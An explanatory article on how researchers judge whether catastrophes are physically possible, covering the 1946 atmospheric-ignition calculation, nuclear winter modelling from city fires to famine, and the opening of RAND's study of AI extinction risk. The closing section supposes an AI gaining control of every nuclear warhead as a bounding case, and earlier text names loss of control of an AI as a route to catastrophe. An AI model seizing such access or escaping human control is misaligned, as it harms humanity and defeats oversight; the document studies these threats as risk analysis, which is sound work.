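# How researchers assess whether AI catastrophes are physically possible

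## What it means to ask whether a catastrophe is physically possible

Researchers have studied human extinction for several decades. Much of the early work dealt with asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war, and later work added artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the proposed causes, describes three routes from AI to a global catastrophe. People could use AI to fight more destructive wars, AI could advance fields such as bioscience faster than anyone can govern them, or people could lose control of a system that plans better than they do. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that many research leaders think such outcomes are highly unlikely.

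Much of this dispute is about what future AI systems will be able to do and what goals they will pursue. A smaller body of work is about whether the physical steps in these scenarios could happen at all.

Asking whether a catastrophe is possible involves four separate questions. Suppose someone claims that a man could flood his neighbour's cellar with a garden hose. The first question is whether this would break a law of physics. It would not, since water runs downhill. The second is whether a workable route exists, which depends on the length of the hose, the height of the cellar window and whether the floor has a drain. The third is whether the man would do it, which depends on his motives. The fourth is how likely the flood is, which depends on all of these factors and others, such as the chance that the neighbour comes home early.

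People who argue about AI catastrophe often confuse these four questions, and the answers can differ. A catastrophe that would break a physical law cannot happen, however strong the motive to cause it. Showing that a catastrophe breaks no physical law establishes little, because physics permits many things that nobody will ever manage to do. Even with a workable route, researchers can't estimate a probability until they specify who or what would take it.

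In the cellar example, the ordered steps from the open tap to the ruined boiler form a *causal chain*, and each step is a *link*. The *source term* is the quantity that the harmful event releases into the world, such as litres of water in the cellar or soot from burning cities in a nuclear war. Researchers measure that soot in *teragrams*. One teragram is a million metric tons, about the mass of the water in 400 Olympic swimming pools. *Physical grounding* is how far a link rests on measurement or physical law rather than assumption. The flow from the tap is well grounded because it can be measured, while the man's temper has to be assumed. A *scenario* describes a course of events without forecasting that it will happen, such as the neighbour's story of coming back from a fortnight in Spain to find the boiler under water.

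Some terms are more specific to AI. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with AI help than with other tools. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. *Doubling time* is the time a self-copying system needs to double in number or mass. For example, duckweed that covers half a pond will cover all of it after one doubling time.

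### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

"Catastrophe" can refer to several outcomes, and an argument that one is possible may not show that another is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, though people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost any meaningful say over its long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it, though people may stay alive and even prosper. A population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct, and concluding that it will become extinct requires further biological and technological assumptions.

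Many authors group such endpoints as *existential risk*. The term *global catastrophic risk* is looser and has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that sets it at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, roughly eighty times as many.

Claims that a catastrophe could cause extinction need the strongest support. People live in almost every environment on Earth, and ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them and leave the rest unable to feed themselves or reproduce. It would also have to prevent people from learning about the threat and responding to it. A disaster that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million alive, and anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what happens to them. Scattered groups can adapt, and a small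 group that can still grow food and raise children can recover.

ÓhÉigeartaigh's survey of the proposed causes supports this. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The epidemics that followed European colonists to the Americas, among the worst in recorded history, killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population, but a tenth survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work showing a plausible path from a natural pandemic to extinction, though he thinks disease could contribute in combination with other factors. Researchers once thought the eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago had nearly wiped out humanity, but more recent evidence suggests it did not. Some scholars expect human populations to survive even an asteroid ten kilometres across, the size that struck at the end of the Cretaceous. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that nuclear war, including nuclear winter,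 is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

None of this rules out extinction, but most of what still has to be shown concerns the later steps leading to it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an illustrative chain for AI: a hazardous process has real effects in the world, the effects spread on a large scale, intervention fails, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and then preservation or recovery fails too. They argue that each transition needs its own evidence, and that proof of serious harm at the start does not establish the final outcome. They offer a conceptual framework and do not estimate the probability of any step. The framework is useful mainly for checking arguments that demonstrate the first step and assume the rest.

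Disempowerment involves a different chain of events. Institutions hand over important decisions to AI systems, people gradually lose the ability to direct events, and eventually they cannot regain it. Nobody has to die, so calculations about soot or lethal doses are of little use in assessing it.

### What a link can rest on

Researchers can support a link in three ways. One is *calibration*, which means setting a model's values, or checking its output, against observed events. For example, the man with the hose can time how long it takes to fill a ten-litre bucket. Calibration is reliable only to the extent that the observed events resemble the one in question, and there are no observed cases of human extinction.

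When researchers can't measure a risk, they often rely on expert judgement, but experts can disagree enormously about unprecedented events. ÓhÉigeartaigh compares two published views on engineered pathogens. Snyder-Beattie and Millett called the likelihood of full extinction "extremely low", though they did not rule it out. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk for the coming century at 1 in 30. Part of the gap may come from the endpoint, since Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes irrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. The rest is a difference of opinion that no experiment has settled.

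The third kind of support is a *bounding calculation*, which uses physical limits to show the most or the least that could happen, without predicting what will. For example, a tap that delivers 20 litres a minute needs at least about 42 hours to fill a cellar of 50 cubic metres. A historical record can also set a limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to derive an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 on the annual probability of human extinction from natural causes. This limit does not cover dangers that people create, and Seth Baum has cautioned that it ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

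### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The best-known bounding calculation about the end of the world comes from the project that built the first atomic bombs. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat the neighbouring air, and the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated the probability as very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out the reaction. The first test went ahead in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a classified Los Alamos report the following year.

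Their method was to compare two rates. On one side is the energy that fusion produces. When two nitrogen-14 nuclei fuse, the most favourable outcome is a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy released. On the other side is the energy that escapes. The fast nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as X-rays when electric charges deflect them, a process called bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy leaves the hot region. The three physicists called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

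safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

Burning can spread only where this number falls below 1.

The most important input, the chance that two colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, had not been measured. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever knowledge was uncertain. They assumed that nuclei fused whenever they came close enough to touch, and that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV. They kept the chance of fusion constant at all energies in one version of the calculation, and in another they reduced it at low energies, where nuclei have to tunnel through their mutual electrical repulsion.

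Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and the safety factor fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees).

A factor of 1.6 is an uncomfortably small margin when the survival of all life is at stake, but there was also a second limit. Alpha particles from fusion travel about 57 metres through air before they give up their energy, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of at least that radius to keep the energy from leaking out. The report estimated that this would require a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Bethe (1946), in a public account of the same problem, gave the temperature of the air or water around an actual bomb as roughly one million degrees. The factor of 1.6 therefore applied at temperatures roughly 100,000 times higher than any bomb of the day could create around itself. In a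 large fireball, photons would also gain energy from the electrons on their way out, which would increase the losses.

The three physicists closed by allowing for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing quantity. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed, so the calculation had erred on the side of caution, as intended. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (1979), Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory examined what a self-sustaining detonation would require. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain one under any circumstances.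 An ocean would need about twenty times its actual share of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to set it off.

The 1946 calculation compared energy rates and did not produce a probability of catastrophe. Turning that comparison into odds would require further judgements, including one about the chance that the calculation is mistaken. A story persists that the calculation did produce a probability. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly told an interviewer in the 1950s that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the report that would yield such a number. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton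 had made it up "off the top of his head".

Researchers can sometimes observe what happens under similar or more extreme conditions in nature. Bethe pointed out that stars contain the same elements as air and water, at higher temperatures than a bomb gives its surroundings, and do not explode. He treated this only as supplementary evidence, because the temperatures inside stars were themselves calculated from theory.

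Physicists who reviewed the safety of a heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, likewise argued that the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of comparable collisions produced by cosmic rays. Their upper bounds on the risk over ten years of operation ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on the assumptions. Kent stressed that these were bounds, not estimates, and that even a tiny bound can be too large when everyone's life is at stake.

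The ignition problem suggests what to ask of any other claimed catastrophe:

- What is the source term? For ignition it was the heat that a bomb delivers to the surrounding air.
- What did somebody measure? In 1946 the physicists had the range of alpha particles in air and a well-tested theory of how hot electrons radiate, but no data on nitrogen fusion.
- What did the researchers assume, and in which direction would an error push the answer? The assumed fusion rate was deliberately too high, so the likely error made the danger look greater than it was.
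- What would show the claim wrong? If the Oak Ridge measurements had found nitrogen fusing several times more readily than the size of its nuclei suggests, the 1946 margin at the highest temperatures would have disappeared.

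## How nuclear winter is modelled, from burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is a proposed global cooling after a nuclear war. Bombs would set cities on fire, and the fires would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Crops would then fail, even in countries that took no part in the war. Researchers have studied this sequence for more than forty years. It involves many more steps than igniting the atmosphere would, and those steps rest on very different kinds of evidence.

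*Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of nuclear winter to 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested that attacks on cities might set the surrounding forests alight and produce dense but short-lived smoke. *Nuclear Winter* (Richard Turco and colleagues, 1983) argued that the cities themselves would burn. Because cities hold much more fuel than forests, their fires could lift smoke high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. Turco and colleagues calculated that after a war of several thousand megatons, daylight could fall to a few per cent of normal and temperatures on land to between −15 and −25 °C. They treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to carry warmth inland from the oceans. Three-dimensional models later in the decade gave milder temperatures. *Willful ignorance of the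 global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) credits the early findings with helping to persuade Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan to cut their arsenals.

Height matters because of rain. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins at roughly 10 to 15 kilometres over most of the world, lies above the weather, and soot there can last for years. The source term for nuclear winter is therefore the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere, and researchers estimate it by multiplying several quantities:

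soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit area × share of fuel burned × soot per unit of fuel × share reaching the stratosphere

The weapons used determine the area burned. Researchers then estimate, in turn, how long soot from the fires stays in the air, how much the planet cools, how much food farmers lose, and how many people starve.

### The war and the fires

The first link depends on decisions in a war that has not happened, so researchers cannot measure it and choose a scenario instead. In the most studied one, India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. The other standard scenario is a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

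Assumptions about how a nuclear war would be fought can go out of date. At the request of the US Congress, a National Academies committee reviewed the whole chain from burning cities to failed harvests in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It found that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. Some also assumed that countries would fire all their warheads, but the committee thought they were more likely to fire about half.

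Most of what researchers know about burning cities comes from the Second World War. The bombing of Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden produced *firestorms*, in which hot air rises so quickly that wind rushes in from every side and fans the flames. A firestorm stays in one place, burns almost everything inside it and lifts smoke high into the air. The Hiroshima fire released about ten times as much energy as the bomb did, so most of the heat that lifted the smoke came from the burning city. In stronger winds, a large fire becomes a *conflagration*, which spreads downwind and doesn't lift its smoke as high.

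Redfern and colleagues cite two rough thresholds from the wartime fires. Firestorms can develop where there are more than 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre of ground and the wind is slower than about 3.6 metres per second.

It is unclear how well these thresholds apply to modern cities. Builders now use different materials, and fire services are better equipped, though a nuclear explosion might destroy their equipment and water supply. A blast wave can start fires by wrecking buildings, but it can also blow flames out and bury fuel under rubble. The National Academies committee judged that scientists understand these effects poorly and that old urban fires may be a bad guide.

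Fuel per unit area should be easier to estimate because people could measure it directly, but foresters have surveyed woodland far more thoroughly than anyone has surveyed cities. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two main research groups, notes that few fuel data exist for cities in developing countries, where the most studied war would take place.

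### A source term worked through

Redfern and colleagues simulated fires in a bed of heavy logging debris, which holds 1.3 grams of fuel per square centimetre. They assumed that all of it would burn and that 2% would turn into smoke, which gives a source term of 0.026 grams of smoke per square centimetre. They chose this fuel because it was the densest available in their wildfire model, and they did not claim that it resembled a city.

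A fuel load of 1.3 grams per square centimetre is 13,000 tons per square kilometre. If 2% of that becomes smoke, each square kilometre produces 260 tons. The standard figure for a war between India and Pakistan is 5 million tons of smoke (5 Tg). Putting that much into the stratosphere would mean burning about 19,000 square kilometres, roughly the land area of New Jersey, if all the smoke rose that high.

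A hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs would burn much less than that. Redfern and colleagues represented the fire from one such bomb as a circle with a radius of 2 kilometres, or about 12.6 square kilometres. A hundred of these circles cover 1,260 square kilometres, and logging debris on that area would produce only about a third of a teragram of smoke. Heavier fuel or sootier burning would have to make up the difference. In the table, the 2% stays fixed and only the fuel changes.

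| Fuel (grams per square centimetre) | Smoke (tons per square kilometre) | Area needed for 5 Tg (square kilometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (logging debris) | 260 | 19,000 |
| 2.6 (used in one simulation of the Hamburg firestorm) | 520 | 9,600 |
| 4 (rough threshold for a firestorm) | 800 | 6,300 |
| 13 (ten times the logging debris) | 2,600 | 1,900 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 1,250 |

So a hundred fires of this size could produce 5 Tg of smoke if the cities held about 20 grams of fuel per square centimetre. Redfern and colleagues expected built-up targets such as apartment blocks and refineries to hold at least ten times as much fuel as logging debris, so 20 grams is not absurd, though it is nearly eight times the load in the Hamburg simulation. Plastics and oil give off more soot per ton than wood, which would reduce the amount of fuel needed.

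Lack of oxygen seems unlikely to limit the share of fuel that burns in a very large fire. A fire goes out when oxygen falls below about 16% of the air. Redfern and colleagues found that, with no fresh air, oxygen in the lowest 200 metres would have dropped just below that limit within half an hour, but winds of up to 15 metres per second blew into the burning area and replenished it.

The part of smoke that matters most for nuclear winter is *black carbon*, the dark particles that absorb sunlight. The rest is mostly paler organic matter. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues note in a December 2025 preprint, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, that the Australian wildfires of 2019 put 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, of which 2.5% was black carbon. If the logging debris burned the same way, producing 5 Tg of black carbon would take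 200 Tg of smoke and a fire of about 770,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Texas.

Large city fires get less oxygen and give off a higher proportion of black carbon, so the true figure should be far smaller. The National Academies committee called the size of this increase in black carbon highly uncertain. In 1990 Turco and colleagues estimated that a full-scale war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would produce 20 to 290 Tg of soot, a range meant to allow for different fuels and soot yields. Most later studies of a full-scale war have used 150 Tg, near the middle of that range.

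### Whether the soot rises high enough

The Kuwait oil fires of 1991 showed that forecasts of how high smoke will rise can be wrong. Carl Sagan, a co-author of the 1983 study, had forecast that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests across southern Asia. Iraqi forces then lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf and cooled the ground beneath it, but most of it stayed in the lower atmosphere and soon dispersed. It did not damage Asian harvests, and Sagan later acknowledged his mistake.

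The oil-well fires contradicted the assumption that very black smoke would absorb enough sunlight to climb from a low altitude by itself. They did not settle how high smoke from burning cities would rise, because burning wells are separate jets of flame scattered over a desert and don't merge into a single column of hot air as a firestorm does.

The main dispute since then has been between a group at Los Alamos, the US weapons laboratory, and researchers at Rutgers University and their colleagues. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) took the scenario with a hundred 15-kiloton bombs and tried to calculate the amount of soot instead of assuming it. They simulated the fireball, how the fire spread and how the smoke rose, and fed the result into a climate model. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of black carbon, not far below the 5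 Tg usually assumed, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

They also ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed directly between 9 and 13 kilometres, and their results resembled the earlier ones. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what soot would do at that height, but disagree about whether it would get there.

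Alan Robock of Rutgers and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos group had simulated the wrong kind of fire. The simulated bomb exploded over an Atlanta neighbourhood that included a country club. According to the critics, the target area held only 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre, compared with an average of 0.91 across the whole simulated area. They also thought the wind was too strong and the simulation too short. Their most important physical objection was that the simulated air was dry. When moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which makes the air rise higher, as in a thunderstorm.

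The Los Alamos researchers defended most of their choices in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019) and ran more simulations with a range of fuel loads. They said that the surface wind had been 2.4 metres per second, slow enough for a firestorm, and that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere rises early in the fire. They agreed that they had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely anyway in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. They had also counted all the burned fuel as black carbon, which greatly overstates the amount of soot. They conceded that the heat from condensation needed more research.

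Later work has mostly contradicted the dry simulation, and a rough calculation shows why. Dry air cools by about 10 °C for every kilometre it rises, while the surrounding air gets only about 6 °C cooler, so a dry plume loses about 4 °C of its extra warmth per kilometre. To rise from 1 kilometre to the bottom of the tropical stratosphere at 15 kilometres, it has to start nearly 60 °C warmer than its surroundings, and more if it mixes with cold air on the way. Simulated firestorm plumes are only about 20 to 30 °C warmer than their surroundings at 1 kilometre.

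Moisture gives the plume extra heat as it climbs. In a simulation with the Los Alamos temperature profile but dry air, soot collects at about 5 kilometres. At 70% relative humidity, it reaches 12 kilometres, the bottom of the stratosphere in that profile.

Redfern and colleagues, including Owen Toon, a co-author of the 1983 study, found a similar pattern in their weaker fires of logging debris. They ran each fire for 90 minutes and measured the share of its smoke that had risen above 9 kilometres, where sunlight might lift it further. For the fire with a 2-kilometre radius, the share was about 9% in dry air with a light wind and 31% at 75% humidity, which is close to the world average near the ground. In a wind of 7.5 metres per second, it was 0.01%. Even a 31% share would more than triple the area in the worked example, to about 62,000 square kilometres.

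Moisture can also bring smoke down. At 25% humidity, Redfern and colleagues found slightly less smoke above 9 kilometres than in dry air, because falling rain and ice drew smoke down. In their model, smoke could not seed clouds and rain did not wash particles out directly. The National Academies committee described the removal of soot by rain as a major unknown. The moist simulations show that a plume can carry air to the stratosphere, but not how much of its soot would get there.

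Researchers can check part of this modelling against real fires. *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compared a plume model with satellite measurements of the Australian fires, whose smoke rose as high as 16 kilometres. The model reproduced the high plumes when it included the fire's heat and moisture. This supports the physics of the rising plume, but forest fires can't be used to estimate how much fuel a city holds.

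Wagman and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, combined a model of individual plumes with a global climate model. They found that the climate effect depended heavily on the fuel. According to a summary by the news site ZME Science, fires in dense urban areas would cool the planet by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. If this is right, much of the dispute between Los Alamos and Rutgers is about what would burn in Karachi or Mumbai.

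### How long the soot stays and how cold it gets

Unlike volcanic ash or the droplets that form from volcanic gas, soot in the stratosphere absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, a process researchers call *self-lofting*. After the Australian fires, instruments tracked the soot as it climbed to 35 kilometres and detected it for at least 15 months.

Researchers can therefore calibrate this link against a real event, but they have to scale it up. The Australian fires put about 22,000 tons of black carbon (2.5% of 0.9 Tg) into the stratosphere. The 5 Tg case is more than 200 times larger, and the 150 Tg case is more than 6,000 times larger.

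The models differ on how long the soot would stay in the atmosphere. This is usually given as an *e-folding time*, the time a quantity takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated 8.7 years for 5 Tg of soot, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in previous studies. With an e-folding time of 8.7 years, 32% of the soot would remain after ten years, compared with 8% for an e-folding time of 4 years. Wagman and colleagues found that the effect on sunlight faded after about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

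The next step, from dimmer sunlight to lower temperatures, has better support because researchers can test it against volcanic eruptions. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius, and climate models reproduce that cooling. The comparison is imperfect because volcanic droplets, unlike soot, mostly reflect sunlight, and they settle out within a couple of years.

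For the hundred-bomb war, Redfern and colleagues cite an estimate that the global average temperature would fall by 1.25 °C for several years and stay 0.5 °C below normal for more than a decade. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulates a full-scale war by injecting 150 Tg of soot into one climate model, and compares the result with an older experiment in another. In both models the global average fell by more than 8 °C. That would be colder than the last ice age, which was about 6 °C below the pre-industrial average, and colder than any period in which people have farmed.

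Rutgers University's *Climate Impacts of 5 Tg Black Carbon Injections In the Published Literature* lists simulations of the smaller war going back to 2007. Almost all of them start with the soot already high in the atmosphere, so their agreement is good evidence of how the climate would respond to the soot, but not that a war would put it there.

The soot would also damage the ozone layer by heating the stratosphere and altering its chemistry. Mills and colleagues calculated ozone losses of 20% to 50% over populated areas after a 5 Tg injection. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, estimated that the extra ultraviolet light would cause 5,300 to 9,800 additional skin cancer deaths in the first 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century. At 150 Tg, they found fewer skin cancer deaths than normal,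 because the soot would initially shade people from ultraviolet light. These numbers are far smaller than the estimated deaths from famine. The effect of the extra ultraviolet light on crops is still unknown.

### From cold weather to famine

Crops are sensitive to small changes in temperature because a shorter growing season can end before the grain ripens. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) ran several crop models with the weather that would follow a 5 Tg injection. According to Robock, Xia and Mian, the study found that world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans would fall by about 12% in the first year. No natural variation on record has caused a loss close to that size.

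A 12% loss would not by itself starve 12% of the world, because people could eat some of the large share of crops now fed to animals and throw away less food. But exporting countries might stop selling, and countries that import most of their grain would suffer much more than the average. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate these effects by combining climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock, for soot injections from 5 to 150 Tg.

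At 150 Tg, Robock and colleagues give a figure of about 6 billion deaths from famine. It depends on a list of assumptions about what people would do:

- International trade in food stops.
- People waste no food, and eat their stored food within the first few months.
- They eat half of their livestock in the first year, and then eat the crops that would have fed the other half.
- Each country gives as many people as possible enough food for normal physical activity, and everyone else starves.

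Xia and colleagues are optimistic in assuming that waste ends but pessimistic in assuming that all trade does. They also left out adaptations such as planting hardier crops or growing food in greenhouses. Robock and colleagues estimate that famine after a smaller war would threaten 1 to 2 billion people. They think current models probably underestimate the harm, because the estimates leave out the loss of fertiliser, seeds, fuel for transport and social order. They may be right, but a population with a year to reorganise its farming might do better than the models predict. There is little evidence for either guess, because nobody has observed a global harvest failure on this scale.

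Another weakness of crop models is that researchers have mainly used them to study warming. The National Academies committee warned that scientists can't simply reverse the findings of those studies to predict the effects of nuclear winter, because warming is gradual and nuclear winter would arrive within weeks.

Even 6 billion deaths would leave well over a billion people alive. Researchers at RAND have examined whether an AI could make a nuclear war cause human extinction.

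### How uncertainty builds up along the chain

Researchers estimate how much soot reaches the stratosphere by multiplying several uncertain numbers, so the errors multiply too. Suppose that fuel per unit area, the share burned, soot per unit of fuel and the share reaching the stratosphere could each be three times too high or too low. If all four errors pointed the same way, the soot estimate would be wrong by a factor of 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and a typical error would be a factor of 9 (3 raised to the square root of 4).

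These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the published range is so wide. The errors in nuclear winter estimates are probably not independent. A city with more fuel burns hotter, and a hotter fire lifts its smoke higher, so an analyst who overestimates the fuel will also tend to overestimate the share of smoke that reaches the stratosphere.

The National Academies committee also concluded, without quantifying it, that uncertainty grows with each step from the explosion to the famine. It identified the least certain steps as the fires and their emissions, where the physics is difficult and the data are thin, and the effects on food, the economy and society, which depend on how people behave. The climate response in between is also uncertain, especially in the oceans, where much of the evidence comes from a single model.

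To give future studies a common starting point, the committee described four wars: an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, a moderate exchange of 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion. It did not estimate the soot, cooling or deaths each would cause, and the study excluded radioactive fallout. Congress had asked for an independent review, and the committee assessed existing research without running any models. An earlier phase of the study had examined classified models of the source term, so outsiders can't check all of the committee's evidence.

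The committee's main recommendation was to compare models systematically, as climate scientists already do for global warming. One group of modellers would estimate the range of smoke that a given fire could produce. The next group would take a fixed set of values from that range and calculate how high the smoke rises, and so on through the later steps. Because everyone working on a given step would start from the same inputs, researchers could see how much of their disagreement came from that step and how much came from earlier ones.

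Robock, Xia and Mian responded in the magazine *Physics Today* in August 2026. They had not served on the committee, but Robock and Xia had produced many of the studies it reviewed. They accepted that the behaviour of fuel and fire in a bombed city was a key unknown, but argued that it was settled that a nuclear war could do severe environmental harm, and that the open question was how to model the full consequences. This is a fair reading for a large war against cities, but it goes further than the evidence for a regional war, where the result still depends on how much soot the fires could lift into the stratosphere.

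Robock and colleagues also complained that the US government was ignoring the subject. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which models nuclear explosions for the Pentagon, concentrates on blast and other immediate military effects. The researchers wrote that the main US agencies offered no money to study the other effects, and they asked Congress to require the agency to model all the effects. They cited strategists who fear that too much attention to humanitarian effects could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might think the United States would hesitate to use its weapons.

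The study by Cheung and colleagues is a good example of what comparing models might uncover. They studied a limited war between the United States and Russia that injects 12 to 24 Tg of soot, a scenario few researchers had examined. They used a Canadian climate model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before, and released the soot over the two countries in the first week of January.

The planet cooled at first, as expected. In the first northern summer, however, temperatures in the 12 Tg case rose to about 0.4 °C above normal on average, and parts of Tibet warmed by 3 to 5 °C in the 20 Tg case. Cheung and colleagues attribute the warming to soot that had stayed fairly low and heated the air. The warm air radiated heat down to the ground, and the stable layers above kept the ground from losing that heat upwards. The cooling returned by the end of the year. Rainfall stayed below normal throughout,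 so the warm summer would have done little to help crops.

In these simulations, more than two-thirds of the soot disappeared within a year, compared with less than a third in earlier models. Between the sixth and fifteenth years, the 24 Tg case was about 0.6 °C colder than normal. In other models, 5 Tg causes more cooling than that in the early years and a similar amount a decade later. Some of the difference comes from the starting month and from soot clumping together, which the Canadian model does not represent. That model also represents the stratosphere coarsely and became unstable above about 40 Tg. But the gap is large, and it arises after the soot is aloft, in the part of the chain that had seemed most secure.

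Doubling the soot also more than doubled the amount that reached the higher layer of the stratosphere where soot lasts longest. At most 2.0 Tg reached that layer with 12 Tg of soot, and at most 5.2 Tg with 24 Tg, because more soot absorbs more sunlight and rises further. Researchers therefore can't safely estimate the effects of a moderate war by taking a fraction of the results for a large one.

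The next major assessment will come from the United Nations, whose General Assembly voted in December 2024 to set up an expert panel on the effects of nuclear war. The panel is due to publish its results in 2027. Robock and colleagues describe the study as the first of its kind by the UN in 35 years. It will cover climate, agriculture, public health and the world economy, as well as the radioactive fallout that the National Academies left out.

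## RAND's test of whether AI could cause human extinction

An AI that set out to end humanity would need a weapon more lethal than nuclear winter, or some way to kill the survivors. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American think tank known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examines whether an AI could find either. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, wrote the study with two RAND colleagues, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, and summarised it for general readers in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

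RAND (2024) assessed AI and five other hazards, including supervolcanoes and pandemics, for the US Department of Homeland Security. That assessment covered global catastrophes as well as extinction. The 2025 study examined only whether AI could cause human extinction. The collapse of society did not count, and Vermeer writes that his team was interested only in "a complete wipeout of our species".

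### A hypothesis to disprove

The three researchers started from the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat." They thought people were too numerous, adaptable and widely spread for any available tool to kill them all. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out in detail how an AI might cause human extinction.

The RAND researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. This let them avoid the dispute about what goals future systems will have. Vermeer also doubted that policymakers could do much with the usual forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%.

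A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it, because somebody might think of another. The hypothesis also includes the word "conclusively", so a scenario that would probably work is not enough to refute it. The method can only test scenarios that someone has described, and even people who fear extinction find it hard to describe them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over its approach to safety, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

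Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined three threats that people commonly regard as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and reached a different conclusion about each.

### Firing every warhead

To calculate an upper limit on the harm an AI could do with nuclear weapons, the researchers supposed that it had somehow gained the ability to launch every warhead in the world, more than 12,000 across nine countries. Vermeer argues that the explosions, soot and fallout would still probably leave survivors.

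The explosions could not reach everyone directly. If each warhead destroyed 100 square kilometres, 12,000 of them would destroy 1.2 million square kilometres, less than 1% of the Earth's land. That area might include most large cities but would leave out most of the countryside.

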